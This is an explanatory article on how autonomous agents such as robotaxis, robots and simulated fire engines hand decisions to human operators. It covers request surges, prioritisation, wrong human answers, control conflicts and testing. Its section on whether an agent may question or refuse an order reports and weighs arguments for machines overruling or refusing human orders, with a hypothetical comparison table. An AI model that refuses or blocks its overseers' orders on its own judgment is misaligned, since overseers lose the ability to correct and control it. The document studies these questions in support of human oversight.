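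Then the power fails in part of the city, and each of the 800 cars there starts requesting help after every four minutes of driving. The other 2,200 cars still send a total of about 37 requests a minute. If the assistants answer those 37 first, they can also answer about 103 requests a minute from the 800 cars.

At that rate, answering each of the 800 cars once takes about 7.7 minutes. A car drives for four of those minutes and waits for the remaining 3.7, including the 30 seconds that the assistant spends on its request. About 387 of the 800 cars are therefore standing still at any time.

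The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its figures are averages and leave out the extra waits when requests happen to bunch together.

| Change to the example | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 minutes | 387 |
| Each request takes 60 seconds | 20 minutes | 667 |
| 120 assistants instead of 70 | 0.5 minutes | 89 |
| Cars ask after every eight minutes of driving | 0.5 minutes | 47 |
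| 400 cars in the area instead of 800 | 0.5 minutes | 44 |

Doubling the time per request makes the wait more than five times as long, because cars outside the blackout still take their share of the assistants' time first. Requests could easily take twice as long in a real emergency, when the scenes are stranger and assistants need longer to understand them.

The assistants can keep only about 413 of the 800 cars moving. Once the area holds more than about 465 cars, each additional car means one more standing still and no more passengers carried overall. The company could therefore take 300 cars off the road and still complete almost as many trips, provided it could park them somewhere safe.

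This example is much harsher than the real blackout, as it would produce about 6,000 long stops an hour, compared with Waymo's 1,593 in 11 hours. But it shows how abruptly a system with spare capacity can fail. The assistants were idle most of the time before the power cut, and the cars' software behaved the same way before and after.

### How many robots one person can handle

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can control "fan-out". If a robot works alone for a time T and then needs a person's attention for a time I, that person can handle at most T/I + 1 robots without any of them waiting. With the invented rates, fan-out is 121 on a normal day and nine in the blackout. If an assistant also needs ten seconds to take in each new scene, fan-out in the blackout falls to seven.

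Fan-out therefore varies even for the same person and robot, so the ratio of operators to vehicles is a poor measure of safety. Waymo's figures imply about one assistant on duty for every 43 cars in its fleet. But some of those cars are in depots at any time, and the company would not tell the San Francisco hearing how many operators it has for the cars in operation. Its fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo.

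Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis but have loosened the rule. That ratio would leave operators mostly idle if each car needed help once an hour, and would provide too few of them if each car needed help half the time.

Fewer requests have to wait when operators share them in a pool. If each of Waymo's 70 assistants had their own 43 cars, more than a third of the requests in the normal-day example would arrive while that assistant was busy. In a shared pool, hardly any would wait, because somebody is nearly always free. Waymo uses a pool, but only staff with the right certification can answer a given type of request, so a surge of one type may overwhelm the smaller group certified to handle it.

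Software can help one person supervise more robots by choosing which robot they should look at. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier project in which software learned one person's preferences while they supervised four robots, then used those preferences to help them supervise 12.

### Deciding which request comes first

In a simple queue, operators answer requests in the order they arrive. This is fair to the cars but ignores how much harm each delay could cause, so an operator could help a car on a quiet side street before one that is blocking an ambulance.

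Ranking requests by loss per minute is better, but the time each answer takes also matters. Suppose car A loses 30 units a minute and needs three minutes of an operator's time, while car B loses 20 units a minute and needs 30 seconds. If the operator helps A first, B waits three minutes and loses 60 units. If the operator helps B first, A waits 30 seconds and loses 15. The standard rule in scheduling is to divide each request's loss per minute by the minutes needed and start with the highest result. Here B goes first, with 40 to A's 10.

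A possible loss should raise a request's priority only if an operator's answer is likely to prevent it. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before a human replies, so a request that the car will probably settle within seconds can go near the back of the queue. Hoque and colleagues mention another method, which ranks mobile robots by how soon each will have to stop. An operator can then help a robot before it stops and becomes an obstacle.

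A more general approach, called a restless bandit problem, treats each robot as an option whose value keeps changing even while nobody attends to it. A stuck robot may get worse or free itself while an operator helps another. The best choice therefore depends on both how bad each robot's situation is now and what would happen to it without help.

Hoque and colleagues studied fleets of robots that learn from the help they receive. All the robots use the same control software, so a correction to one improves the others. The researchers measured return on human effort, which is the number of tasks a fleet completes divided by the human time it uses, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people.

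The method sends operators first to robots that cannot continue, such as one that has fallen over, then to robots that are uncertain about which action to take, and finally to those that are likely to fail soon. Each operator must stay with a robot for a minimum time, to prevent constant switching. For an initial period, operators leave fallen robots where they are and spend their time teaching instead, because robots with poor control software would soon fall again.

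The researchers simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The method completed more tasks than every alternative and achieved up to 8.8 times their return on human effort. Its advantage in return was smaller on the cube task, and the robots needed more resets. Hoque and colleagues suspect that quick resets mostly gave the robots more chances to drop the cube. It is therefore not always best to help a robot first because it cannot continue.

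In a physical trial with four robot arms and two people, the method only slightly outperformed the alternatives. The arms had to push a block to a target, and people sometimes chose at random between two equally good pushes. The software learned from these choices to be uncertain, even though either push would have been fine and it needed no help.

The simulated supervisors were programs, and the method assumes that all supervisors are equally good, understand each scene perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. An operator in a blackout may need longer to understand each new junction, so the 8.8 figure is weak evidence of how much ranking would help a robotaxi company. The study is better evidence that the order of help can matter a great deal even when the amount stays the same.

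Ranking also needs information that the cars may not have. The car blocking the fire engine in San Francisco might have reported only that it was waiting at a dark signal. The firefighters and the mayor knew how urgent it was, but the city's staff were on hold. Since April 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also order the cars out of an area electronically. A company should use these calls and orders in its ranking, so that a firefighter's call moves the right car to the front of the queue.

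### Freeing cars that block one another

Most ranking methods treat each robot separately. During the blackout, a resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his flat. Such cars can block one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing them may be difficult unless the company treats its fleet as one system.

Suppose the first car in a line loses 5 units a minute and four cars stuck behind it lose 20 each. Freeing the first car could save up to 85 units a minute, because the other four cannot use any advice until it moves. Ranking each car by its own loss would put the first car last, and an operator who followed that ranking would waste two minutes on the other four, at 30 seconds a request.

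To rank the cars correctly, the fleet's software needs a record of which car is blocking which. It could build one from the cars' positions and planned paths. If three cars block one another in a circle, the software also has to find one that can safely reverse, and if none can, send somebody to the junction. The operator should receive one request about the whole group, with a view of the junction and a proposed order for clearing it.

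This record would be less complete in mixed traffic, because the obstacle may be a delivery van or another company's robotaxi. But a company can at least avoid sending more of its own cars towards the jam.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith listed several reasons the cars might have stalled, including a loss of communications and cars rejecting their operators' advice. He also suspected that companies lack good systems for assessing, queuing and reassigning requests when there are too many to handle. A poor system could cause far longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. In its explanation, Waymo confirmed that there was a backlog but didn't say how well it had managed the requests.

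### One answer for many agents

If one cause has triggered hundreds of requests, a single answer may settle most of them. In the invented example, answering one request from each of the 800 cars takes 400 minutes of staff time. A person who recognises the blackout could tell all the cars in seconds. Waymo's new regional marking works similarly. Likewise, if a shared database rejects the password of 20 coding agents, their user should receive one question instead of 20.

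Applying one operator's answer to every agent risks spreading a single mistake to all of them. If operators are right 95% of the time and answer 800 cars' requests separately, about 40 cars get a wrong answer. If all 800 cars share one answer, there is a 5% chance that every car gets a wrong one. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but 800 cars making the same mistake together could be far worse than 40 mistakes spread over an evening.

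The company has time to check a shared answer much more carefully. If three people judge the question independently and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 5% to about 0.7%. This takes 90 seconds of staff time instead of 400 minutes. The improvement is smaller if all three see the same misleading picture.

A shared answer should also cover only what the agents have in common. An operator can tell every car in a district that the signals have no power, but each car still has to judge whether it is safe to cross, because that depends on who else is at the junction. The answer also needs an expiry time, because a car that still treats the signals as dark after the power returns could misread a working one.

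### Asking less often

When requests don't share a common cause, the company can lower the escalation threshold as the queue grows, so that cars ask for help less readily. The fleet's software could send every car a penalty for making a request, based on how much the request would delay others, and each car would add that penalty to its own calculation.

In the earlier example with ten cars waiting, a charge of 100 lowered the threshold from 70% to 45% for a decision in which an error counts as a loss of 400. If an error counts as a loss of 10,000, the same charge lowers the threshold only from 94% to 93%. The charge therefore mainly removes requests about minor matters and leaves the dangerous ones in the queue.

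The drawback is that the cars will make more mistakes just when conditions are unusual. Their confidence may also be less reliable, since citywide blackouts are probably rare in the data engineers used to calibrate it. Designers should therefore exempt decisions that a fixed rule reserves for people, and should drop precautionary requests, such as Waymo's confirmation checks, first.

### Adding staff or removing cars

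In the hypothetical blackout, about 107 assistants would be just enough to keep up with the requests, and 120 would leave some margin. But on a normal day only 25 would be busy. Staffing 50 extra seats around the clock would take more than 200 employees, each working about 40 hours a week. They would have little to do for most of the year, so they would get little practice for the day they were needed.

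A cheaper option is to train people who normally do other jobs and call them in, but they may arrive too late. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. Waymo told Senator Markey in its letter that it bases staffing plans on expected mileage and on past requests by city and time of day. That method suits ordinary variation, but a power cut can multiply requests without any change in mileage.

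The engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In a Reuters analysis published by the Cyprus Mail, she and Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety, also call for extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. This makes sense because the largest possible surge in requests grows with the number of cars that share the same software. During a surge, a few extra staff could be enough for a company with 50 cars in a city, but not for one with 800.

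A company can take cars out of service faster than it can hire more operators. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. CDLLife reports that California's new rules also allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

Withdrawing cars still has drawbacks. Passengers lose a ride when other transport may have failed too, and the cars have to return through the same dark junctions, sending requests for help on the way. In San Francisco, the power cut had also affected the facilities they were returning to. A company therefore needs parking places outside its depots and a plan for bringing the cars back in groups.

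Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's incident-response manager told the hearing that the company had not paused immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Waymo could have done both by refusing new trips in the affected area while letting current passengers finish theirs. By its timeline, it could have started when requests surged at about 5 p.m. The invented example suggests that even a partial cut in new trips would have helped.

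Waymo has since acted earlier. Five days after the blackout, it paused its San Francisco service because of a flash-flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 18 November 2026, it tracked an approaching storm for hours and reduced its fleet, then paused the Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m., as Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports. At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. Remote staff needed half an hour to get one of them, with a passenger inside, into the right-hand lane.

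Waymo paused the service at 4 a.m. the following Monday, with more storms forecast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the company said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. It had discussed the forecast with the city for several days, but during the blackout officials had struggled to reach the company by phone.

Five stranded cars in a storm can't be compared directly with 1,593 stops in a blackout, because Waymo counted the stops over 11 hours and included brief ones, and because a flooded street can trap a car however quickly an operator answers. Unlike a storm, a substation fire comes without a forecast, so for sudden failures like this the company needs to decide in advance what will trigger a cut in service. In the invented example, it could stop sending cars into an area once requests reach 112 a minute, which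 is 80% of what the staff can answer. Between 112 and 140 requests a minute, operators still answer quickly and the cars can still drive themselves out of the way.

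## Handling human decisions that conflict or are wrong

Under most handover rules, the agent carries out whatever the human decides. The escalation threshold can account for human error when the agent chooses whether to ask, but not once the reply arrives. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, complain that designers often treat the operator as an infallible last resort. This is understandable, since an agent that has just asked for help is poorly placed to judge the reply, but the agent may still have information that the operator lacks.

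### Fire engines with a human commander

DEFACTO is a disaster-response simulator from Milind Tambe's research group, which also worked on the office assistants. In it, a human incident commander and a team of software-controlled fire engines try to put out fires before they spread to neighbouring buildings. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) reports that in earlier experiments with the simulator, human advice sometimes made the team perform worse.

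Orders can interfere with work that the engines have already divided among themselves. Suppose three engines are just containing a fire when the commander sends one of them to another street. The two left behind lose control of the first fire while the third spends its time driving. Either the engines' plan or the commander's might have worked alone, but the mixture fails. Schurr and colleagues explain that even a capable commander can make this mistake, because the commander sees the whole disaster but nobody can supply an accurate, up-to-date view from each engine's position. They conclude that a team can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human input.

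### Settling a disagreement before the deadline

RIAACT was their attempt at something in between. It extends the kind of planning the office assistants used by recording, after each decision, whether the other party agrees with it. A human's decision is "inconsistent" if the agents expect it to make the team's result substantially worse, and "consistent" if they expect an improvement or don't know enough to object. Whether a human or an agent made the decision, the team can then execute it at once or first try to resolve the disagreement.

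Resolving a problem with a human decision takes an uncertain amount of time, so the plan depends heavily on how much time is left. The office assistants' planner divided time into steps. Long steps can make a planner miss the last moment when an action is worthwhile, while very short steps create so many states that planning is too slow for an emergency. RIAACT treats time as continuous. For each state, it calculates how the value of each action changes with the time remaining, and the team takes the action with the highest value at that moment.

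In the paper's example, ten buildings can catch fire. The agents' decision saves six if the human agrees and five otherwise. The human's decision saves 7.5 if the agents agree and six otherwise. (The paper prints the human's two figures the other way round, but resolving a disagreement would then make the result worse.) The two sides disagree half the time, so if disagreements are left unresolved, the human's decisions save 6.75 buildings on average and the agents' save 5.5. The human takes about three seconds to decide, and the agents take half a second. Passing a decision on or executing it also takes half a second. Resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five.

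| Situation | If enough time remains | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The agents hold the decision | Pass it to the human, until 3.9 seconds before the deadline | The agents decide |
| The human holds the decision | The human decides, if more than 3.6 seconds remain | Pass it back to the agents |
| The agents have decided and the human disagrees | Resolve the disagreement, if at least 14.8 seconds remain | Execute the agents' decision |

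The first cut-off is close to the average time needed to pass on, make and execute the decision, which is four seconds. The last one is much earlier because resolving would save only one more building, six instead of five, while missing the deadline would lose all five. Resolving is therefore worthwhile only if it has a better than five-in-six chance of finishing in time, which requires between 14 and 15 seconds.

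Schurr and colleagues then tested the approach in DEFACTO with six fire engines. The agents objected to a decision that a simulated commander had already made, and the fires would become uncontrollable in 8.7 seconds. The objection was useful half the time. Averaged over 50 runs, the RIAACT policy saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the commander's decision. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The advantage was smallest, though still statistically significant, when resolving them took 12 seconds on average with a standard deviation of two. This remaining advantage is hard to explain, because only about one in 20 such disagreements would be resolved within 8.7 seconds.

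The commander in the test was a program, so the test does not show whether a human commander could hear an objection and reconsider in a few seconds. The model also assumes that resolving a disagreement always improves the team's decision, but in practice the party who was right may give way. Schurr and colleagues deliberately left open how the two sides should reach agreement, and Tessier and Dehais criticise a later version of the model because it does not specify who has priority if they can't agree.

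When any engine detects a problem with an order, the whole team commits to a single attempt to resolve it, so the commander receives one objection instead of six. This part of the design would be useful with any method.

### The wrong answer in Austin

The remote operator who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin had no such objection to consider. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. When it drove on, the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all.

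May Mobility told Senator Markey in a letter that its system can "reject, adjust or delay" a suggestion, and Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Such checks work when a car can compare a suggested path with the obstacles it detects. But the operator in Austin answered a question rather than suggesting a path. The answer removed the car's reason for waiting, and the car could then plan its own way past the bus.

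A veto would also have depended on software with a poor record of judging when to pass a stopped school bus. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. That defect was in the driving system, so human error can't account for every illegal pass. The repair may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator is questioning how well the recall worked.

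An agent can do better by treating a human's answer as evidence to combine with its own. Suppose the car puts the chance that the bus is loading at 60%, and operators answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

If passing a loading bus counts as a loss of 10,000, driving on after the first operator answers "No" has an expected loss of about 730. Asking a second operator adds a loss of only 100, including the extra wait, so it is well worth doing. If the second operator also answers "No", the chance that the bus is loading falls to 0.4% and the expected loss to about 41, so a third opinion is not worthwhile. If passing a loading bus counted as a loss of only 400, the car should accept the first answer.

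A second opinion adds less if both operators see the same misleading picture. The second operator should therefore get a different camera view or a narrower question, such as whether the stop arms are out, and should not see the first operator's answer.

Waymo says it immediately decertifies operators who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. This may prevent future mistakes, but it does not correct a wrong answer already sent to a car. A button for withdrawing a recent answer might help, if the operator notices the mistake in time and does not fear being decertified for using the button.

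### A correct order that did not last

The opposite failure led to a crash on 8 May 2026. According to the summary of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), police were directing traffic by hand at a junction and signalled a Waymo car to stop, which it did. When cross-traffic briefly hid the officer and the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that had come out from behind a large obstruction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the fault.

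The car's software applied the officer's order only while the officer was in view. An order to stop should remain in force until the person who gave it, or somebody with the same authority, lifts it. If the officer walks away, the car needs another way to get the order lifted, such as asking a remote operator after a minute whether anybody is still directing traffic.

Several people may also give one agent conflicting orders. A remote operator might suggest a path through a junction where a police officer has told the car to wait. The designer has to decide in advance whose orders take priority. In this case the officer's should, because the officer is at the scene and has legal authority over traffic. California regulators recently showed how seriously they take police control of the road. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that they banned Waymo from the state's freeways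 after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock.

### Conflicts over who is in control

A human and a machine can also conflict when neither has given a bad order. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, sort conflicts into three kinds. In a logical conflict, the human and machine have contradictory goals, as when one is trying to climb and the other to descend. In a physical conflict, their goals are independent, but they cannot achieve both because the goals require the same limited resource, such as engine thrust. In a knowledge conflict, they have the same goal but different information.

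One example of a knowledge conflict comes from a test flight of an unmanned helicopter in July 2011. The software was flying to the first of three waypoints when it began to rain, and a safety pilot took manual control to land. On the way, the pilot happened to fly over the first waypoint, so the software counted that stage as complete. When the rain stopped and the pilot returned control, the helicopter set off for the second waypoint. The pilots and about a dozen colleagues had expected it to head for the first, and they began to panic because they mistook its correct behaviour for a fault.

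The other case involved an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, and as the aircraft approached it, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off. The pilot then selected a different climb mode, which cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft climbed past the target altitude.

Pizziol and colleagues propose two remedies. Either both parties must take part in any change that affects them both, or the one that makes the change must inform the other. They warn that informing a human is unreliable, because people can miss or misread a message.

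People are especially likely to miss an alarm when they are in conflict with an autonomous agent. In flight-simulator experiments that Tessier and Dehais summarise, operators in conflict with a mission-management system gave nearly all their attention to resolving it and neglected visual and audible alarms. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling. A louder alarm may not help, because the person cannot disengage from what they are doing.

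Tessier and Dehais describe a similar experiment with a ground robot. Thirteen people each took manual control of the robot to identify a target on video. The experimenter then triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start back to base by itself. Three signs on the screen showed the change: the battery icon turned orange, the control mode blinked, and a line of text read "Back to base". Eye-tracking confirmed that nine of the 13 missed them. These nine kept trying to steer towards the target while the robot was heading back to base.

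In a second experiment, the software replaced the video for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine of 11 people gave control back immediately. The other two understood the message but thought they still had time to finish. The difference between the experiments is large for such small groups, but the message was also clearer than the original signs, so removing the video may not explain all of it. Hiding the video is suitable only when the machine is stationary or can keep itself safe. It would be dangerous if the operator were steering a car, which travels about 18 metres in four seconds at 10 mph.

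### Whether an agent may question or refuse an order

Researchers who worry most about human error want the machine to have some say when it disagrees with a human. Tessier and Dehais argue that control should go to whichever party is more capable in the current situation. They cite the protections that let an autopilot take over when a crew is about to exceed the aircraft's safe limits. Schurr and colleagues give agents less power. In their test, an agent can object to a human decision, but the decision stands if there is no time to resolve the objection. Many defenders of human authority could accept that rule.

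Those defenders worry about an agent that is confident and wrong. If it may refuse any order that it judges harmful, it may also refuse the order that would correct its mistake. Tessier and Dehais themselves acknowledge that when only the machine can change its level of autonomy, operators cannot take over even if they believe it is behaving wrongly. The human may also know something that no sensor records, and somebody has to be accountable for the result. The safeguard against such an agent is an override that the machine cannot block. On the helicopter, the safety pilot had a switch that cut off the automation entirely and could keep control for as long as necessary.

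Both positions allow the agent to object to an order. Suppose people give an agent 1,000 orders, 50 of them wrong. The agent objects to 40 of the wrong orders and, by mistake, to 38 of the right ones. After each objection, the human reconsiders the order and decides correctly 90% of the time.

| What the agent does when it objects | Wrong orders carried out | Right orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys anyway | 50 | 0 |
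| Refuses | 10 | 38 |
| Questions the order and accepts the reply | 14 | 4 |

Questioning an order prevents nearly as many mistakes as refusing it and blocks far fewer good orders, and the human still makes the final decision. But questioning takes time and depends on the operator actually reconsidering the order. An operator who has learned to dismiss objections will let most of the wrong orders through.

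When there is no time to question an order, an agent should treat orders to stop differently from orders to proceed. A wrong order to stop usually does little harm, so the agent should obey at once and raise any objection afterwards. A wrong order to proceed past a possible danger can do irreversible harm, so a brief delay to check it is easier to justify. Under this rule, the car in Austin would have waited for a second opinion. The rule fails where stopping is dangerous, as on a railway crossing, so the designer has to decide beforehand which orders the agent may delay in those situations.

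Outright refusal is easiest to defend when the agent enforces a limit that people set in advance and can inspect, such as never driving into a pedestrian, and hardest to defend when the dispute is about goals. If a commander chooses to save a village instead of a power station, autonomous fire engines can report that the village will probably burn anyway, but having better information about the fire does not give them the right to overrule the commander.

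The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for remote operators' location, qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report on their work. Better operators would make fewer wrong decisions, but they would still make some. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. By that standard, a company can't excuse a crash by pointing out that the car followed its instructions, or that the human gave the right ones.

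An autonomous system needs to detect when a human has overridden it, even if it cannot block the override. The helicopter's software could not detect the position of the safety pilot's switch, so when the pilot crossed a waypoint under manual control, the software counted it as progress on its own plan. With a signal from the switch, the software could have prompted for the stage to resume, without being able to block the pilot from taking over.

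## Testing a handover policy and judging it

An assessor has to test the agent, the operator and the fallback together. Five measures cover most of what can go wrong.

| Measure | What the assessor counts |
|---|---|
| Missed handovers | Decisions that the agent kept and got wrong |
| Needless handovers | Requests about decisions that the agent would have got right alone |
| Response time at the slow end | The time within which operators answer 99% of requests, with unanswered requests included |
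| Outcome after handover | The share of handovers that end well, judged after the agent has acted on the answer |
| Idle time | How long agents stand waiting, and where |

As with drivers taking the wheel, an average response time doesn't show how long the slowest responses take. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" could still be accurate if 20 of every 1,000 requests took five minutes.

The outcome needs to be measured separately from response time, because a quick reply can be wrong. Motional, which runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, judges its remote staff partly by whether they complete each request and how long they take. If "complete" meant only that the car moved on, the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin would count as a success.

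### What a policy saves

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions and would get 60 wrong without handovers. Each handover carries a penalty of 100 and each error a penalty of 400. Under its policy, the agent hands over 150 decisions, including 48 of those 60. The handovers add 15,000 and the 12 remaining errors add 4,800, for a total penalty of 19,800.

| Policy | Total cost if the human is always right | Total cost if the human errs in 5% of handovers |
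|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Hand over 150 decisions | 19,800 | 22,800 |
| Hand over every decision | 100,000 | 120,000 |

If the human makes no mistakes, the policy saves 4,200 compared with never handing over. If the human errs in 5% of handovers, the saving falls to 1,200. At 7%, the saving disappears, and the company would do better to let the agent decide everything.

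The saving is fragile because 102 of the 150 handovers are needless. Each one costs 100 and gives the human a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With a human who errs 5% of the time, halving the needless handovers would save about 6,100, while adding 12 handovers to cover all 12 missed errors would save about 3,400. In this example, the designer should reduce needless handovers first.

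The conclusion changes with the stakes. If an error costs 4,000, never handing over costs 240,000, while the same handover policy costs 93,000, even though the human sometimes makes mistakes. An assessor should calculate separate totals for minor and dangerous decisions, because in a combined total, good results on many minor decisions can outweigh bad results on the few dangerous ones.

In real operation, nobody knows how many decisions the agent would have got wrong, because its own choice isn't usually recorded after a human answers. The designer can fix this by having the agent log its choice before it receives the reply. If the agent withdraws a request because it has settled the question itself, the assessor still has to check that its answer was correct.

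### Why a low handover rate proves little

Suppose two agents each hand over 10 of every 1,000 decisions to a human who makes no errors. Working alone, the first agent would get 10 of the 1,000 wrong, and it hands over nine of those. The second would get 100 wrong, and it hands over 10 of those. With the original costs, the total is 1,400 for the first agent and 37,000 for the second, even though their operators receive the same number of requests.

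To tell them apart, the assessor has to examine decisions the agents kept. This takes a large sample. The agent in the main example kept 850 decisions and got 12 of them wrong, so a random sample of 100 would have a 22% chance of containing no errors. The assessor can find more errors by concentrating on decisions with low confidence, sudden braking or public complaints, but should keep some random checks to catch errors the agent made with high confidence.

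Companies' own reviews often start from agents' requests for help. Tesla told Senator Markey that it randomly audits these requests to see whether its operators acted correctly. May Mobility searches a database of interactions for ones its staff could have handled better. Such reviews can reveal an operator's bad answer but not a missed handover, because an agent that never requested help leaves no request to review.

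Changes in the mix of requests are also hard to interpret. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. If 90 of 100 requests were once about these obstacles, the new share could mean that almost all of those 90 have disappeared and the total has fallen to about 11. It could also mean that the cars still make those 90 requests but now ask about so many other things that the total has risen to 1,500. Motional attributes the change to better lane changes and avoidance, which is plausible, but the change in share isn't enough to confirm it.

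### Four tests and what failure looks like

To test how the agent responds to an operator's silence, the assessor has it send a request and makes sure nobody replies. The assessor should repeat this in places where waiting is safe and in places where it isn't, such as a junction or a railway crossing. The agent fails if it waits indefinitely, stops somewhere dangerous, or takes the action it was unsure about. The assessor should also test the agent with an operator who opens the request and then does nothing, since an acknowledgement may make the agent wait longer. A reply that arrives after the fallback has begun should not interrupt it unless the agent has checked that the change is safe. For cars on motorways, UN Regulation 157 contains some limits the assessor can use.

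A burst test has to involve many agents and the real staff. The company can replay the requests from a past blackout and increase their rate until the slowest answers take too long. It should mix in cases with known answers, since operators under pressure may keep up only by looking less carefully. The system fails the test if urgent requests wait behind trivial ones, if cars are left stopped in traffic, or if the queue keeps growing after the company has used its reserves.

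The company should also close one of its remote centres during the test. Waymo told the senator that its software automatically moves work to another centre after an outage. But Waymo's emergency team works only in the United States, so the two centres in the Philippines could not take over its work. Closing only a Philippine centre would not reveal this weakness.

Testing what happens when a human gives a wrong answer involves testing both the agent and the people. To test the agent, the assessor gives it false replies in simulation or on a closed track and counts how many it acts on. Waymo says it checks every software release to confirm that its cars refuse unsafe paths. The test should also include false answers to factual questions, like the one in Austin, and correct answers, because otherwise an agent that rejects everything would pass.

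The company can test its operators by slipping recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue. If an operator answers 59 of these scenes without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the operator's error rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 scenes without a mistake. The scenes should include difficult ones, or the result will apply only to easy requests.

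The assessor should cut the connection before the request leaves, while the operator is studying the scene, and just after the reply, because it can fail at any of these moments. Motional's cars are designed to make a minimum-risk manoeuvre if they lose the connection during a request, and Waymo's can drive on to find a suitable place to pull over. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that such plans assume a car can reach safety without the help it has just asked for. The assessor should therefore cut the connection when the car is already stuck or confused, not only when it is driving normally on an open road.

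A slow connection can be worse than a lost one because an outdated reply may still arrive. May Mobility's system is designed to block expired commands. An assessor can test this kind of protection by delaying a reply until a cyclist has entered the suggested path or a traffic signal has changed. The agent fails if it treats the reply as current.

Companies should also run these tests together. The San Francisco power cut produced a burst of requests and affected Waymo's own facilities on the same afternoon, so a company that had passed each test separately could still have been unprepared.

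### What an outside audit can establish

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors examined training and working practices and spent several days watching operations at a site. They concluded that the company followed an industry best-practice document on remote assistance. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the auditors also reviewed cybersecurity and checked whether staff were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them remotely. To Waymo's knowledge, no company had undergone such an audit before.

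This is useful evidence that the company has procedures and that its staff follow them, but much weaker evidence that the procedures work in an emergency. Waymo's announcement gives no error rates, response times or results from a surge of requests. The San Francisco blackout and the school-bus incident both happened within about two months of the announcement.

The standard also came from the industry. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published it in 2023, and Aurora, a member, says it led the work on the definitions. Companies that write their own standard have little reason to include a test they might fail, although involving them is a sensible way to collect expertise.

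In *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, the engineer Philip Koopman says that a remote worker's error has already caused one Waymo car to run a red light, and that nobody outside the company continually checks whether its daily practice matches its claims. An audit every few years would not resolve this objection, since a software update can suddenly change when cars ask for help. Auditors could instead repeat the four tests after major updates and draw their own random samples from the logs.

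### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

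These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because the dates no longer depend on when technical standards are ready. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

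Article 14 will not apply directly to robotaxis even then. The amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few of the Act's articles to vehicles, not including Article 14. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs broadly agrees. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, officials must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write rules for vehicles.

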